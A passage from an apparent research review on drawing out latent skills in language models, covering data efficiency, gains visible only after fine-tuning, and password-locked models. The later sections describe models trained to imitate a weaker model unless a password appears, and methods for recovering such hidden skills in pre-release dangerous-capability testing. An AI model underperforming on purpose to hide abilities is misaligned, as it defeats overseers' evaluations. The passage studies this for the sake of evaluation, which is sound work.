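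*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that drawing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

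A model that learns a skill from a little training may have had only relevant prior knowledge, not the skill itself. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) withheld astronomy, Chinese or the programming language Rust from the pretraining of 12 models with 20 to 300 million parameters, then measured how much training on the missing subject they needed. To close half of the accuracy gap, eleven of them needed only 1.9–7.5% as many tokens on that subject as a model starting from scratch. They learned from so little data that an observer might have concluded they already knew the subject.

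The same study trained 7-billion-parameter models without ever requiring them to predict the capital of a country. Late in pretraining, the models could learn the capitals with 1.1–1.8% of the usual number of tokens. Learning a list of wrong capitals took 12 times as many tokens, so the models had probably picked up part of the true pairings from other text. A model can evidently have partial knowledge of a fact or skill, and the amount of training it needs shows how much was missing. There is therefore no sharp line between drawing out knowledge and teaching it.

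### Improvements hidden until fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze found with checkpoints of OLMo-1B that some of the improvement from pretraining appears only after fine-tuning. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat during pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones, until the benefit levelled off at about step 424,000. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test that the base model learned during pretraining, fine-tuning did not improve the score at any checkpoint.

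The later checkpoints may already have had a skill that they could not express, or they may have been better at learning one from the 6,000 training examples, just as models that had not seen astronomy learned it with less training after general pretraining. Fine-tuning every checkpoint on a few dozen examples would help distinguish these explanations, because an existing skill should appear almost at once. The checkpoint results also come from a single small model.

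Improvements that appear only after SFT matter to developers who choose pretraining data by testing base models. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on 20 benchmarks before and after SFT for models pretrained on nine data mixtures. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. Science and commonsense scores before SFT predicted the scores after it fairly well. For MNLI, the correlation in the smaller models was −0.34, so mixtures that scored higher before SFT tended to score lower after it.

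With only nine mixtures, a correlation must be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to be clearly different from chance, so the negative correlation for MNLI may reflect no real relationship. That would fit Sun and Dredze's findings. If base models are all close to guessing on MNLI, the differences between their scores are mostly noise and cannot predict anything.

How much of a base model's ability stays hidden depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared base models with the best scores that post-trained models reach for the same amount of pretraining compute. Base models were already close to those scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction following. Post-training therefore has more room to improve skills than knowledge, whether by bringing out existing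 abilities or teaching new ones. However, MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so it may hide failures to recall knowledge.

### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

When a method gets a weak result from an ordinary model, the cause may be the model or the method, because nobody knows how well the best possible method would do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) solves this problem by deliberately hiding a skill. It fine-tunes models to perform normally when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password is a known ceiling for measuring how much of the skill a method recovers without the password.

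A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden skill completely. Training on one hidden skill could also bring back others, even those with different passwords, which suggests that the training weakened a general habit of underperforming rather than teaching each skill again. When the researchers could grade the model's answers but had no good answers to show it, reinforcement learning still often worked. However, they warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable in this situation, which would arise, for example, if a model could do something better than any person available to demonstrate it.

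A follow-up study from 2025, *The Elicitation Game*, compared several methods for bringing out hidden skills in models. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt, or writing the first words of the answer for the model, worked reasonably well. Steering the hidden states was ineffective, although it had restored many facts in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

Given these results, developers who want to know before release whether a model could do something dangerous need to fine-tune it on the task as well as prompt it. A low score from prompting alone shows only that those prompts failed, and someone with a small set of good examples might later get much better performance from the same model. The fine-tuned score is still only a lower bound on the model's ability, and a less certain one where good demonstrations don't exist.

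Password locks may also be easier to undo than natural failures. Fine-tuning created them, so they may resemble Jain and colleagues' wrappers, which are small changes on top of a skill the model had used shortly before. Gaps from pretraining can be much harder to fix, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their invented biographies. When fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the model may lack it, or may hold the knowledge in a form that this training cannot bring out.
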